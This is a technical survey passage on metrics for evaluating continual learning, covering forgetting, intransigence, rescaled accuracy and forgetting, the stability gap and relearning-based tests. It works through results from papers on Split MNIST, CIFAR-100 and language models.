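Chaudhry and colleagues compared EWC with sequential fine-tuning and several other methods, measuring average accuracy, forgetting and intransigence. They trained a small fully connected network on Split MNIST, with the digits in numerical order, and a convolutional network on Split CIFAR-100. They evaluated every method both with the task given and under class-incremental testing. Their version of EWC keeps a single running estimate of each weight's importance instead of a separate one for every past task.

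The table gives their results without stored examples, with forgetting and intransigence converted to percentage points. Intransigence is for the last task only.

| Test | Method | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task given | Fine-tuning | 90.3% | 12 | 0.1 |
| | EWC | 99.3% | 0.1 | 1 |
| MNIST, class-incremental | Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 62 | 29 |
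| | EWC | 55.8% | 8 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, task given | Fine-tuning | 44.4% | 36 | 2 |
| | EWC | 72.8% | 0.1 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100, class-incremental | Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 36 | −6 |
| | EWC | 23.1% | 3 | 17 |

EWC's scores on MNIST are nearly perfect when the task identity is given. Chaudhry and colleagues warned that such results make the problem look solved.

On class-incremental MNIST, EWC beats fine-tuning on both accuracy and forgetting, but its intransigence is 77 points. Since the reference model can't score above 100%, the EWC network must have recognised at most 23% of the 8s and 9s just after training on them. To average 55.8% over all five tasks, it must have averaged at least 64% on the older digits. It therefore behaved more like the freezer than like a model that balances old and new tasks.

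Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the high intransigence to training on 8s and 9s without any old digits, which leaves the network unable to compare new classes with old ones. Storing just ten examples of each old digit made both methods more accurate, though they would look worse if judged by forgetting alone. EWC's intransigence fell from 77 points to 22 and its average accuracy rose to 79.7%, while its forgetting rose from 8 points to 14. Synaptic intelligence, which the paper calls Path Integral, changed more. Its intransigence fell from 80 points to 5 and its average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 78.7%, while its forgetting rose from 11 points to 24.

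Intransigence can also mislead, because a model that learns each new task by overwriting the old ones scores well on it. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, fine-tuning with 25 stored examples per class had an intransigence of −30 points, which means that it did better on the last ten classes than joint training did. Yet its average accuracy was only 12.9% and its forgetting was 64 points. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative intransigence as positive forward transfer, meaning that earlier tasks helped with the new one. A simpler explanation is that the network was biased towards the newest classes at the expense of the old ones, whereas joint training had to do well on all of them.

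EWC's accuracy gains in the class-incremental tests have not held up well. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, EWC was less than one point ahead of fine-tuning in this setting on both Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. The two studies used different networks, versions of EWC and ways of assigning classes to tasks, and their results don't show which of these differences matters.

### Does a weak learner have less to forget?

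A low forgetting score can be a sign of poor learning, because a model can't forget much if it learned little. In Riemer and colleagues' results on 20 tasks of rotated digits, EWC finished with a higher average accuracy than fine-tuning (58.0% against 53.4%) even though it forgot more, losing an average of 20.4 points compared with 5.4. EWC finished ahead because its learning accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 58.8% for fine-tuning.

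The amount of training can change which method forgets more. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits, EWC forgot more than fine-tuning after one pass through the data (19 points versus 8). After five passes, fine-tuning had learned each task much better but forgot far more than EWC (40 points versus 11).

*New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder case among replay methods that see each new example only once. On CIFAR-100, MIR forgot more than the simpler ER-Ring (7.8 points versus 5.2), but it had higher learning accuracy (70.0% versus 63.2%) and higher final average accuracy (65.0% versus 61.3%).

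Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, argue that average forgetting is unfair to methods that learn well. They propose relative forgetting (RF), which measures the share of its best accuracy that a model has lost on each task:

$$RF = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max_{j \le i \le K}\left(1 - \frac{a(K,j)}{a(i,j)}\right)$$

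They illustrate it with two imaginary learners and five tasks of two classes each. The first learner has 30% accuracy after task 1. After task 2 it has 25% accuracy on both tasks, and after tasks 3, 4 and 5 it has 20%, 15% and 10% on every task so far. The second learner is always half as accurate. Average forgetting is 12.5 points for the first learner and 6.25 for the second, so the weaker learner looks more stable. But each has lost 67%, 60%, 50% and 33% of its peak accuracy on the four old tasks and nothing on the newest, which averages to a relative forgetting of 42% for both.

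This is a good reason not to report average forgetting alone, but a weaker reason to replace it. The first learner has a learning accuracy of 20% and the second 10%, so reporting learning accuracy alongside average forgetting would already show which one learned more. Whether to measure forgetting in percentage points or as a proportion depends on the question. Both learners lost the same proportion of their correct answers, but the first lost twice as many, which matters to someone who relied on them.

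Wang, Michel and colleagues also use relative forgetting to link learning and retention to final accuracy. They give LA × (1 − RF) as an approximate lower bound on average accuracy. The bound holds exactly for each individual task, but it can fail for the averages. In their example, the formula gives 11.6% for the first learner, whose average accuracy is 10%, and 60.9% for the accumulator, whose average accuracy is 60%. Both estimates are too high because the tasks with the highest initial accuracy also lost the largest share of it. The identity with backward transfer gives the average accuracy exactly.

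The approximation still supports their main argument that research on models that see each example only once has concentrated on forgetting and neglected learning. Jung and colleagues also found that learning accuracy was 10 to 20% lower in this setting than when models could train on each task repeatedly. To improve learning accuracy, Wang, Michel and colleagues designed a training scheme in which two networks learn from the same data and from each other's predictions. With a memory of 2,000 images, the scheme raised replay's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 31.9% to 44.5%.

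Relative forgetting also has problems when a model learns nothing. The freezer's accuracy on tasks 2 to 5 is always zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Dividing by the peak doesn't correct for the growing number of classes either, so the guesser has a relative forgetting of 40% even though it never had any knowledge to lose.

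## Rescaling scores by what a random classifier would get

Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, argue from the guesser's case that the standard scores need a correction for the growing number of classes. Their random classifier faces the same five tasks of two classes. By the end, its accuracy has dropped by 40 points on task 1 and by 15, 6.67 and 2.5 points on tasks 2, 3 and 4. Its average forgetting after the fifth task is therefore

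$$AF_5 = \frac{40 + 15 + 6.67 + 2.5}{4} = 16.04$$

A random guesser has nothing to forget, so Michel and colleagues call its drop in accuracy setup-induced forgetting. Masana and colleagues had objected to forgetting scores for the same reason. Average accuracy also falls, so Michel and colleagues try to correct it too. They add that a model that remembers each task perfectly can still lose accuracy on old tasks if it never learned to tell classes from different tasks apart.

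Forgetting scores also rise in real systems that discard very little. Ahrens, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Read Between the Layers*, adapt a pretrained image network to the first task and then freeze it. From then on, they only add each training image's internal features to running totals, one for each class and one that records how the features vary together. The classifier works from these totals, and later tasks erase nothing from them. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100 it finished with an average accuracy of 92.0%, close to the 93.6% that joint training of the full network achieved. Yet its average forgetting rose as tasks arrived, and Ahrens and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of classes the model must tell apart. (New classes do alter the shared total, so some of the rise could have another cause.)

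### Deriving the rescaled accuracy

Rescaled average accuracy (RAA) starts from a ratio, the model's average accuracy divided by that of a random classifier with the same choice of classes. The random classifier scores 1/C_k on every task, so the ratio is

$$\frac{AA_k}{1/C_k} = C_k\,AA_k$$

After five tasks, the accumulator's 60% is six times the guesser's 10%, so its ratio is 6. A perfect classifier has the highest possible ratio, C_k, which reaches its maximum of C_K at the end of the sequence. Dividing by that maximum keeps the score between 0 and 1:

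$$RAA_k = \frac{C_k}{C_K}\,AA_k$$

This formula holds even if the tasks differ in size. In the five-task example, the multipliers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which gives the following RAA in per cent:

| After task | Overwriter | Freezer | Guesser | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

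The accumulator's average accuracy falls from 90% to 60% over the same period, while its RAA more than triples.

When all tasks have the same number of classes, C_k/C_K equals k/K, and the k cancels against the 1/k in average accuracy:

$$RAA_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a(k,j)$$

RAA is then the model's mean accuracy over the whole sequence, counting tasks that have not yet arrived as zero. It rises whenever the accuracy on the new task exceeds the total accuracy lost on the old ones. On its fifth task, for example, the accumulator reaches 70% and loses a total of 34 points on the other four. Dividing the net gain of 36 points by five tasks gives the 7.2-point rise in the last row of the table.

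### Deriving the rescaled forgetting

Rescaled average forgetting (RAF) uses the same two steps, but the guesser's forgetting takes longer to work out. Suppose that every task has n classes. The guesser scores 1/(nj) on task j when that task arrives and 1/(nk) after task k. The average drop over the k − 1 old tasks is

$$AF_k^{guess} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(\frac{1}{nj} - \frac{1}{nk}\right) = \frac{H_k - 1}{n(k-1)}$$

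where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. To get the right-hand side, note that the terms 1/j add up to H_k − 1/k and that the k − 1 copies of 1/k add up to 1 − 1/k. The difference is H_k − 1. With two classes per task and k = 5, H_5 is 2.2833, and 1.2833/8 gives the 16.04% from before.

The ratio of a model's forgetting to the guesser's is therefore AF_k × n(k − 1)/(H_k − 1). It is largest when the model has lost everything (AF = 1) at the end of the sequence (k = K). Dividing by that maximum cancels n and leaves

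$$RAF_k = b_k\,AF_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{(H_K - 1)(k-1)}{(H_k - 1)(K-1)}$$

RAF does need tasks of equal size, because otherwise the guesser's accuracy doesn't fall in the regular pattern 1/n, 1/(2n), 1/(3n). For five tasks, the multipliers from task 2 onwards are 0.642, 0.770, 0.888 and 1. The four learners then have these values of RAF in per cent:

| After task | Overwriter | Freezer | Guesser | Accumulator |
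|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.2 | 0 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 77.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 88.8 | 0 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 16.0 | 25.5 |

The guesser still has a forgetting score of 16.04%, now at every step. RAF makes the guesser's curve flat, so a reader can compare the shape of another model's curve with it. But RAF doesn't remove the false forgetting that motivated it, because dividing one positive number by another can't produce zero.

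Both multipliers equal 1 after the last task, so neither correction changes the final scores. After any earlier task, every method gets the same multiplier, so rescaling can't change which method is ahead.

The guesser's forgetting is also much smaller on common benchmarks than in the example. For CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, the formula gives 2.1 points, while Chaudhry and colleagues measured 36 points of forgetting for sequential fine-tuning. The guesser's score doesn't measure how much accuracy a competent classifier loses when its choice gets harder, which could be far more than two points because it has more to lose.

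### What Michel and colleagues read from the curves

Michel and colleagues interpret a constant RAA to mean that the model's accuracy is falling exactly as a random classifier's does. This can happen when the model keeps its performance on past tasks but fails to learn new ones efficiently, or when it learns new tasks perfectly but forgets older ones. The freezer and the overwriter are extreme versions of these two cases, and both have a flat RAA of 20%. Michel and colleagues say that in either case a constant RAA indicates "a failed stability-plasticity trade-off".

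According to Michel and colleagues, a rising RAA means that the model, like the accumulator, learns more than a random classifier and can still accumulate knowledge as the task gets harder. Average accuracy falls both for such a model and for one that fails the trade-off, so the two are hard to tell apart without the rescaling. They therefore present RAA as a way to tell whether a change in performance comes from the number of classes or from a failed trade-off.

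However, the direction of the curve doesn't distinguish the overwriter from the freezer. A researcher still needs a separate measure of retention, such as RAF, which is high for the overwriter and zero for the freezer.

### The experiment on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Michel and colleagues tried the new scores in class-incremental tests where the model sees each image once unless it stores a copy. They split CIFAR-100 into 10 tasks of ten classes and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, into 100 tasks of two. They compared fine-tuning, experience replay and GDumb. The replay memory held 2,000 images, chosen so that every image seen so far had the same chance of being included. GDumb fills a memory of the same size with roughly equal numbers of images from each class. Before each test, it trains a model on only the stored images.

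Average accuracy fell along similar curves for all three methods on both datasets, but the RAA curves differed more. On Tiny ImageNet, GDumb's RAA levelled off around task 25, and Michel and colleagues conclude that GDumb couldn't accumulate knowledge correctly after that. Replay's RAA kept rising until about task 65 on Tiny ImageNet and didn't level off on CIFAR-100, so they suggest that replay had reached its maximum learning capability only on Tiny ImageNet.

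A plateau in RAA corresponds to a steep fall in average accuracy. The number of classes quadruples between task 25 and task 100, so if GDumb's curve stayed level over that period, its average accuracy would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. The likely reason is GDumb's fixed memory, which holds about 40 images per class when there are 50 classes but only 10 when there are 200. GDumb's model trains only on this memory, so the plateau could occur without new training overwriting old knowledge.

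The captions of the result plots don't match the text. They give five tasks for each dataset, and one places GDumb's plateau on CIFAR-100. The text is probably right about the number of tasks, since a sequence of five can't have a plateau at task 25 or 65. It is less certain from the wording alone which dataset GDumb's plateau belongs to, but the ten-task version of CIFAR-100 has no task 25.

Michel and colleagues take fine-tuning's nearly constant RAA, which was close to zero, as a sign that it has no plasticity. But their own account of constant curves allows another explanation, that the network masters each new task and forgets all the others. With 100 equal tasks, such a network would have an RAA of 1% throughout.

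Michel and colleagues found RAF less informative. Average forgetting was roughly constant or rose slightly for all methods, while RAF rose strongly for fine-tuning and replay and less so for GDumb. They acknowledge that RAF showed no specific phases of training, but they defend its rising trend with an example. With ten classes per task, a 60% loss between tasks 1 and 2 occurs while the number of classes doubles from 10 to 20. Between tasks 9 and 10, the number of classes grows only from 90 to 100, so the same loss is harder to attribute to the added classes. RAF rescales 60 points of forgetting to 25.7 after the second of ten tasks and leaves it at 60 after the tenth.

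However, much of the increase comes from the formula itself. For 100 tasks, b_k rises from 0.085 at task 2 to 1 at task 100. If a model's average forgetting stayed constant, its RAF would still grow nearly twelvefold, so a rising RAF curve needs to be read alongside the original average forgetting curve.

Nicolas Michel and Toshihiko Yamasaki co-wrote both this paper and the later 2023 paper by Wang, Michel and colleagues, which proposed relative forgetting as its measure of stability. The two measures give different pictures of the later paper's stronger imaginary learner, whose accuracy falls steadily from 30% to 10%. Relative forgetting rises steadily from 8.3% after task 2 to 42% after task 5, while RAA goes from 6% to 10%, 12%, 12% and back to 10%. By RAA, the learner accumulates knowledge until the third task, gains nothing from the fourth and loses some on the fifth, where it ends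 with the same score as a random classifier. Relative forgetting doesn't show that the learner's final accuracy is no better than chance.

### Placing a score between guessing and joint training

Michel and colleagues suggest that future work could measure difficulty by more than a random classifier's performance. An earlier score already did so. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, compare a model with both a random classifier and joint training. Write r_j for the random classifier's accuracy on task j, and m(k,j) for the accuracy on task j of a model trained jointly on tasks 1 to k. Their forgetting ratio is

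$$\rho(k,j) = \frac{a(k,j) - r_j}{m(k,j) - r_j} - 1$$

The score divides the continual learner's improvement over guessing by joint training's improvement over guessing, then subtracts 1. It is averaged over the k tasks seen so far. A value of −1 means the model does no better than guessing, and 0 means it matches joint training. If guessing scores 10% on a task, joint training 90% and the continual learner 60%, the score is 50/80 − 1 = −0.375, so the learner is missing 37.5% of joint training's improvement over guessing.

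Serrà and colleagues needed a common scale because each of their eight tasks was a separate image dataset, with between 10 and 100 classes. An accuracy of 50% is five times chance on a ten-class task and fifty times chance on a hundred-class one. The model was given the task identity of each test image, so r_j depended only on the classes in task j and stayed the same as more tasks arrived. The ratio therefore corrected for differences between tasks, whereas RAA corrects for the growing number of classes to choose from. In a class-incremental version, r_j would have to become 1/C_k.

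Their method, hard attention to the task (HAT), learns a mask for each task that switches units almost fully on or off. When the network trains on later tasks, HAT blocks changes to a weight to the extent that earlier tasks use both units it connects. The table gives the average forgetting ratio over ten random task orders for HAT and some of the methods they compared it with.

| Method | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
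|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | −0.14 | −0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Freezing all layers except the last | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Progressive neural networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Learning without Forgetting looked competitive after two tasks, the setting it was designed for, but scored below plain fine-tuning after eight. Fine-tuning and freezing had the same ratio after two tasks, even though fine-tuning lets every layer change and freezing lets almost none change.

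The name "forgetting ratio" is misleading because the ratio also reflects failures to learn. PathNet and progressive neural networks reserve separate weights for each task, so neither can forget, as Serrà and colleagues note. The negative ratios of these two methods must come from poor learning. PathNet learned the first task well but had increasing difficulty with later ones, while progressive networks did poorly at first and then improved. Serrà and colleagues still report that HAT reduced forgetting by 45% after eight tasks, relative to progressive networks, the best of the other methods. This figure is a reduction in the shortfall from joint training, which combines losses on old tasks with failures to learn new ones, much as average accuracy does.

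Mei, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *TaskDrop*, later used the ratio for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with one task for each product category. One baseline trained a separate network for each category. These networks can't forget one another's tasks, but their forgetting ratio averaged −35.6% over three sets of categories. A single network trained on the categories in turn, with no protection for its shared weights, had −15.6%. Reviews of different products use many of the same words to praise or complain, so training on one category helps with the next. The separate networks missed that benefit, and its absence shows up in the ratio as forgetting.

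Mei and colleagues also found the ratio more sensitive than average accuracy. After two tasks from the full set of 24 categories, their method, TaskDrop, had an accuracy of 81.2% and a competitor, KAN, had 81.4%, but the methods' ratios were −8.5% and −3.8%. The ratio is more sensitive because its denominator is the margin by which joint training beats guessing. Suppose guessing scores 50% and a model finishes five points below joint training. If joint training reaches 90%, the ratio is −12.5%, but if it reaches only 60%, the ratio is −50%. Tasks on which joint training barely beats guessing can therefore dominate the average and make it noisy. Across ten task orders, the ratios for TaskDrop and KAN had standard deviations of 3.5 and 4.5 points, about as large as the gap between them.

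*ARROW* rescales rewards in reinforcement learning in a similar way, with 0 for random performance and 1 for the performance of an agent trained on that task alone. It then defines forgetting as the drop in the rescaled reward between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence. Rescaling first matters because an agent that never rises above random performance has zero forgetting under this definition, but would get the worst possible score under the forgetting ratio.

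### Subtracting lucky guesses

Guessing also affects multiple-choice tests of language models, although the number of options doesn't grow. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) counts the questions that a model answers correctly before a round of training and wrongly afterwards. If the model guessed independently at random between two options each time, this would happen on 25% of the questions, because the four combinations of right and wrong are equally likely.

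To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among the c options. If it knows a share s of the answers, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/c, so

$$s = \frac{c\,a - 1}{c - 1}$$

If a model has accuracy a on questions with c options, (1 − a)/(c − 1) of its answers are lucky guesses. The rest of its correct answers are the most it could forget. Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it, subtract the result from the raw forgetting, and set any negative value to zero. For the two random classifiers, this gives 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, the formula gives 8%, although the paper's example gives about 6%.

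The correction is too small for a model that knows some of the answers. If a model knows half the answers on a four-option test, guesses the rest afresh each time and doesn't change between tests, 9.4% of the questions will go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 4.7% and counts the other 4.7% as forgetting. This happens because it uses the error rate over all questions, and the model is more likely to miss the ones it guesses.

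Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, use the formula for s to work out how much knowledge a model could lose in fine-tuning. Their model, Janus-Pro-7B, both answers questions about images and generates images. Before fine-tuning, its known share on MMLU, a test with four options per question, was 32.3%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 49%. If accuracy fell by five points, the model would have lost about a fifth of what it knew. Colasurdo and colleagues applied the correction to all their single fine-tuning runs and still found that none caused a detectable loss on the benchmarks.

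The same formula also works in class-incremental tests if c is the number of classes seen so far. The guesser's known share is then zero at every step, and so is its forgetting, so subtraction removes the false forgetting that remains in RAF. The accumulator's known share of task 1 falls from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 points instead of 35. But its average forgetting across the four old tasks only falls from 25.5 points to 24.7, which suggests that luck accounts for very little of its decline.

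However, adding classes changes more than the odds of a lucky guess. The formula assumes that a model which knows an answer will still give it when there are ten options instead of two, but a network that never learned to compare old classes with new ones may not. The assumption about guessing can also fail. The overwriter scores 0% on old tasks, where a random classifier would score 10%, so its known share comes out at −11%.

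*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) avoids both assumptions by keeping the set of possible answers fixed. Its "cumulative forgetting" treats all the tasks up to some point as one larger task and allows only that task's classes as answers, however many the model has seen since. For the first two tasks in the running example, the model always chooses among the same four classes. The guesser scores 25% on them after both task 2 and task 5, so its forgetting is zero. A drop in another model's score therefore can't come from having more classes to choose from. Unlike RAA and RAF, this measure can't be calculated from the accuracy table. The researcher has to test the model again with the later classes excluded, and a 1 that the model now mistakes for a 9 counts as correct if 1 is its best answer among the older digits.

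## Testing during training and after brief relearning

The scores described so far come from tests at the end of each task and measure only whether the model's top answer is right. Some researchers argue that such tests miss how performance on old tasks changes during training, how quickly the model could relearn a task it seems to have forgotten, and how close its wrong answers are to being right.

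### The stability gap

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every training update. In one experiment, a network with replay learned Split MiniImagenet, which has 20 tasks of five classes of photographs each, with about 200 updates per task. When a new task began, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply and then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap. Tests at the end of each task miss the drop because they come after the recovery.

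De Lange and colleagues explain the stability gap in terms of gradients. When a network has just finished training on its old tasks, the gradient of their loss is close to zero, so the first updates on a new task follow the new task's gradient almost entirely, even with replay. These updates raise the loss on the old tasks, and its gradient grows until the replayed images pull the weights back. On this account, replay preserves old tasks partly by relearning them. EWC has the same weakness, because the gradient of its penalty is zero until the weights move. De Lange and colleagues also found stability gaps with EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting. Gradient episodic memory, which checks each step for conflicts with old tasks, had an even larger gap than replay on Split MNIST.

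The pattern also appears outside image classification. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) reports that language models trained further on medical text got worse at medical tasks for about the first 5 billion tokens (pieces of words), then improved. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents to balance a pole and changed how the agents perceived its position from task to task. With each of the four learning algorithms they tried, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one task change.

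### Minimum accuracy and worst-case accuracy

De Lange and colleagues propose two scores that record the low points. Write a_n(j) for the accuracy on task j after update n. Average minimum accuracy takes the lowest value for each old task since the model finished learning it, and averages over the old tasks:

$$\text{min-ACC}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\min_{n} a_n(j)$$

Worst-case accuracy combines this with the accuracy on the newest task, using the same weights as average accuracy:

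$$\text{WC-ACC}_k = \frac{1}{k}\,a(k,k) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\,\text{min-ACC}_k$$

Suppose the accumulator's accuracy on each of its four old tasks briefly drops to 20% during task 5 and then recovers to the value in the table. Its minimum accuracy would be 20%, and its worst-case accuracy would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30%, half its average accuracy of 60%. The scores from earlier sections would not change.

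On Split MiniImagenet, replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its minimum accuracy was 0.5%. Its worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, nearly all of it from the newest task. The measured minimum depends on how often the researcher tests. On Split MNIST, with about 500 updates per task, minimum accuracy was 73.0% when tested after every update, 77.4% after every ten, and 91.3% after every hundred.

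Minimum accuracy is also more sensitive than average accuracy to differences between tasks. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three tasks of MNIST digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

### When all the old data remain available

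In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) found that the stability gap remained even when replay used all the old data instead of a stored sample. At each new task, they trained the network jointly on the full data of that task and all earlier ones. The result suggests that storing a better sample would not be enough to remove the gap.

Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, removed the change of task as well. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, trained a network on the first half, and then continued training on both halves together. The new images had the same classes and distribution as the old ones. Test accuracy nevertheless dropped from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10, and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100. The networks needed roughly 3,500 to 4,500 updates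 before they consistently exceeded their earlier accuracy.

So a stability gap can occur without missing data or a new kind of task, although missing data makes it worse. When Kamath and colleagues continued training on only the second half of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 20%. They also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after the second stage, and the loss stayed low along the whole line. Training could therefore have reached the same result without the drop. This suggests that the temporary drop in accuracy comes from a fault in how training moves the weights and isn't necessary for learning the new data. Kamath and colleagues don't offer a new explanation for the fault, but they did find that the first updates improved accuracy on the images in each update while lowering it on the test set.

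One contributor is momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks jointly on Split MNIST with and without momentum. Both versions finished with an average accuracy of 99.0%, but the minimum was 72.5% with momentum and 95.9% without.

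The single-weight model shows how this can happen. Its joint loss, (w − 1)² + (w + 1)², is lowest at w = 0. Starting from w = 1, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w toward 0 without crossing it, and the old loss rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If each step also includes 90% of the previous step, w overshoots to −0.81, and the old loss peaks at about 3.3 before settling at 1.

Momentum is only part of the cause, because without it the network's accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 still fell to 68.7% before recovering to 89.5%. The abrupt switch between tasks also seems to matter. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) phases in the new task gradually and reports a much smaller drop on the same benchmark. Hess and colleagues tried correcting the direction of each training step with the method from gradient episodic memory, which helped on rotated digits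 but often made results worse on photographs.

### How to read a low minimum

Minimum accuracy doesn't show whether a model recovered. On Split MiniImagenet, minimum accuracy was 0.5% for replay and 0.0% for sequential fine-tuning, yet average accuracy was 32.9% for replay and 3.3% for fine-tuning.

A low minimum also doesn't prove that accuracy dropped. In some of Hess and colleagues' experiments, the network saw each new image only once. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the network sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, joint training finished at 49.8% with a minimum of 35.5%, but the accuracy curves had no clear stability gap. The network probably hadn't finished learning each task when the next one arrived, so its accuracy on old tasks started low and rose later.

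Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, avoid this problem by measuring from the accuracy just before the new task begins. If accuracy on an old task falls from 60% to a low point of 15%, their score is (60 − 15)/60 = 75%. (They attribute most of the gap to the network's output layer.)

As with average forgetting, a model can still get a good score by learning little. The freezer, for example, has no stability gap. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of their training method that lost little accuracy on old tasks, but only because they learned the new classes less well.

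Testing after every update requires as many tests per task as there are updates, which was about 200 on Split MiniImagenet. De Lange and colleagues found that 1,000 test images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test sets, and they suggest running the tests on separate hardware while training continues. The low points in accuracy matter for a system that has to keep working while it learns. If a company releases a model only after training has finished, nobody uses it during a stability gap, and the ordinary final accuracy describes what users get.

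### Relearning as a test of memory

If recall of old facts recovers during training, the model may have lost less at the low point than its test score suggested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented biographies and then only on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

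Psychologists can detect such knowledge by measuring how quickly people relearn. Someone who can no longer recall a list of words may still learn it faster the second time, which is evidence of memory that a recall test does not detect. Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect in 1885. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to continual learners.

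They trained image classifiers with six methods, including sequential fine-tuning, replay and EWC, and saved a copy of the network after each task. They then gave each copy 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 training examples from one task, adjusted its weights with ten gradient steps, and tested it on that task. They did this for every task in the sequence, including those the network hadn't reached yet. The five benchmarks were:

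- Split MNIST;
- CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten randomly chosen classes;
- CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five randomly chosen classes;
- CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five related classes;
- MNIST in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated about 20 degrees further.

Without examples from an old task, fine-tuned networks often scored near chance on it. With five examples, they regained much of their old accuracy and nearly matched methods that had replayed old images throughout training. The examples helped much more on old tasks than on tasks the networks had never seen, so the networks weren't simply learning quickly from scratch. The number of examples is unclear, however, because the appendix describes five for the whole task, while the discussion refers to examples per class, which would mean up to ten times as many.

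*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a stricter comparison. In one version, a language model learned an invented fact. In the other, it saw the same name and the same answer equally often, but never together. Both versions then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. When Zhou taught the original facts again, the model that had once learned them improved faster in all three runs. Relearning them took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts it had never seen in any form.

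Savings can be much larger. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two robot-control models. The pretrained one regained its best success rate on old tasks in less than 10% of the original training steps, while the one without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time. Two models with similarly low success rates before relearning can therefore need very different amounts of training to recover.

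### Measuring how fast a model adapts

Inamdar and colleagues also used few-shot tests to measure plasticity. Learning accuracy, the usual score, was nearly the same for most methods because they all learned the current task well with its full training data. Accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed much more between methods. EWC did well on the short Split MNIST sequence but got steadily worse at learning from a few examples on the 20-task sequences.

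Their per-shot plasticity score measures how early the improvement comes. Write e(k) for the error after k examples, joining the tested values with straight lines, and m for the largest number of examples. The score rescales the error so that its highest value is 1 and its lowest is 0, then takes the average over the curve:

$$\text{SAUCE} = \frac{1}{m}\int_0^m \frac{e(k) - e_{min}}{e_{max} - e_{min}}\,dk$$

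The name stands for "scaled area under the adaptation curve", and lower is better. (This version follows the paper's description. The printed formula subtracts the lowest error at a different point, which can give values above 1.)

Suppose two models both start with an error of 80% and reach 20% after ten examples. The first has errors of 80, 40, 30, 25 and 20% after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, while the second improves at a constant rate. The first scores 0.15 and the second 0.5. But a model whose error only falls from 80% to 79% would also score 0.15 if its curve had the same shape as the first model's, so the score needs to appear alongside the accuracies.

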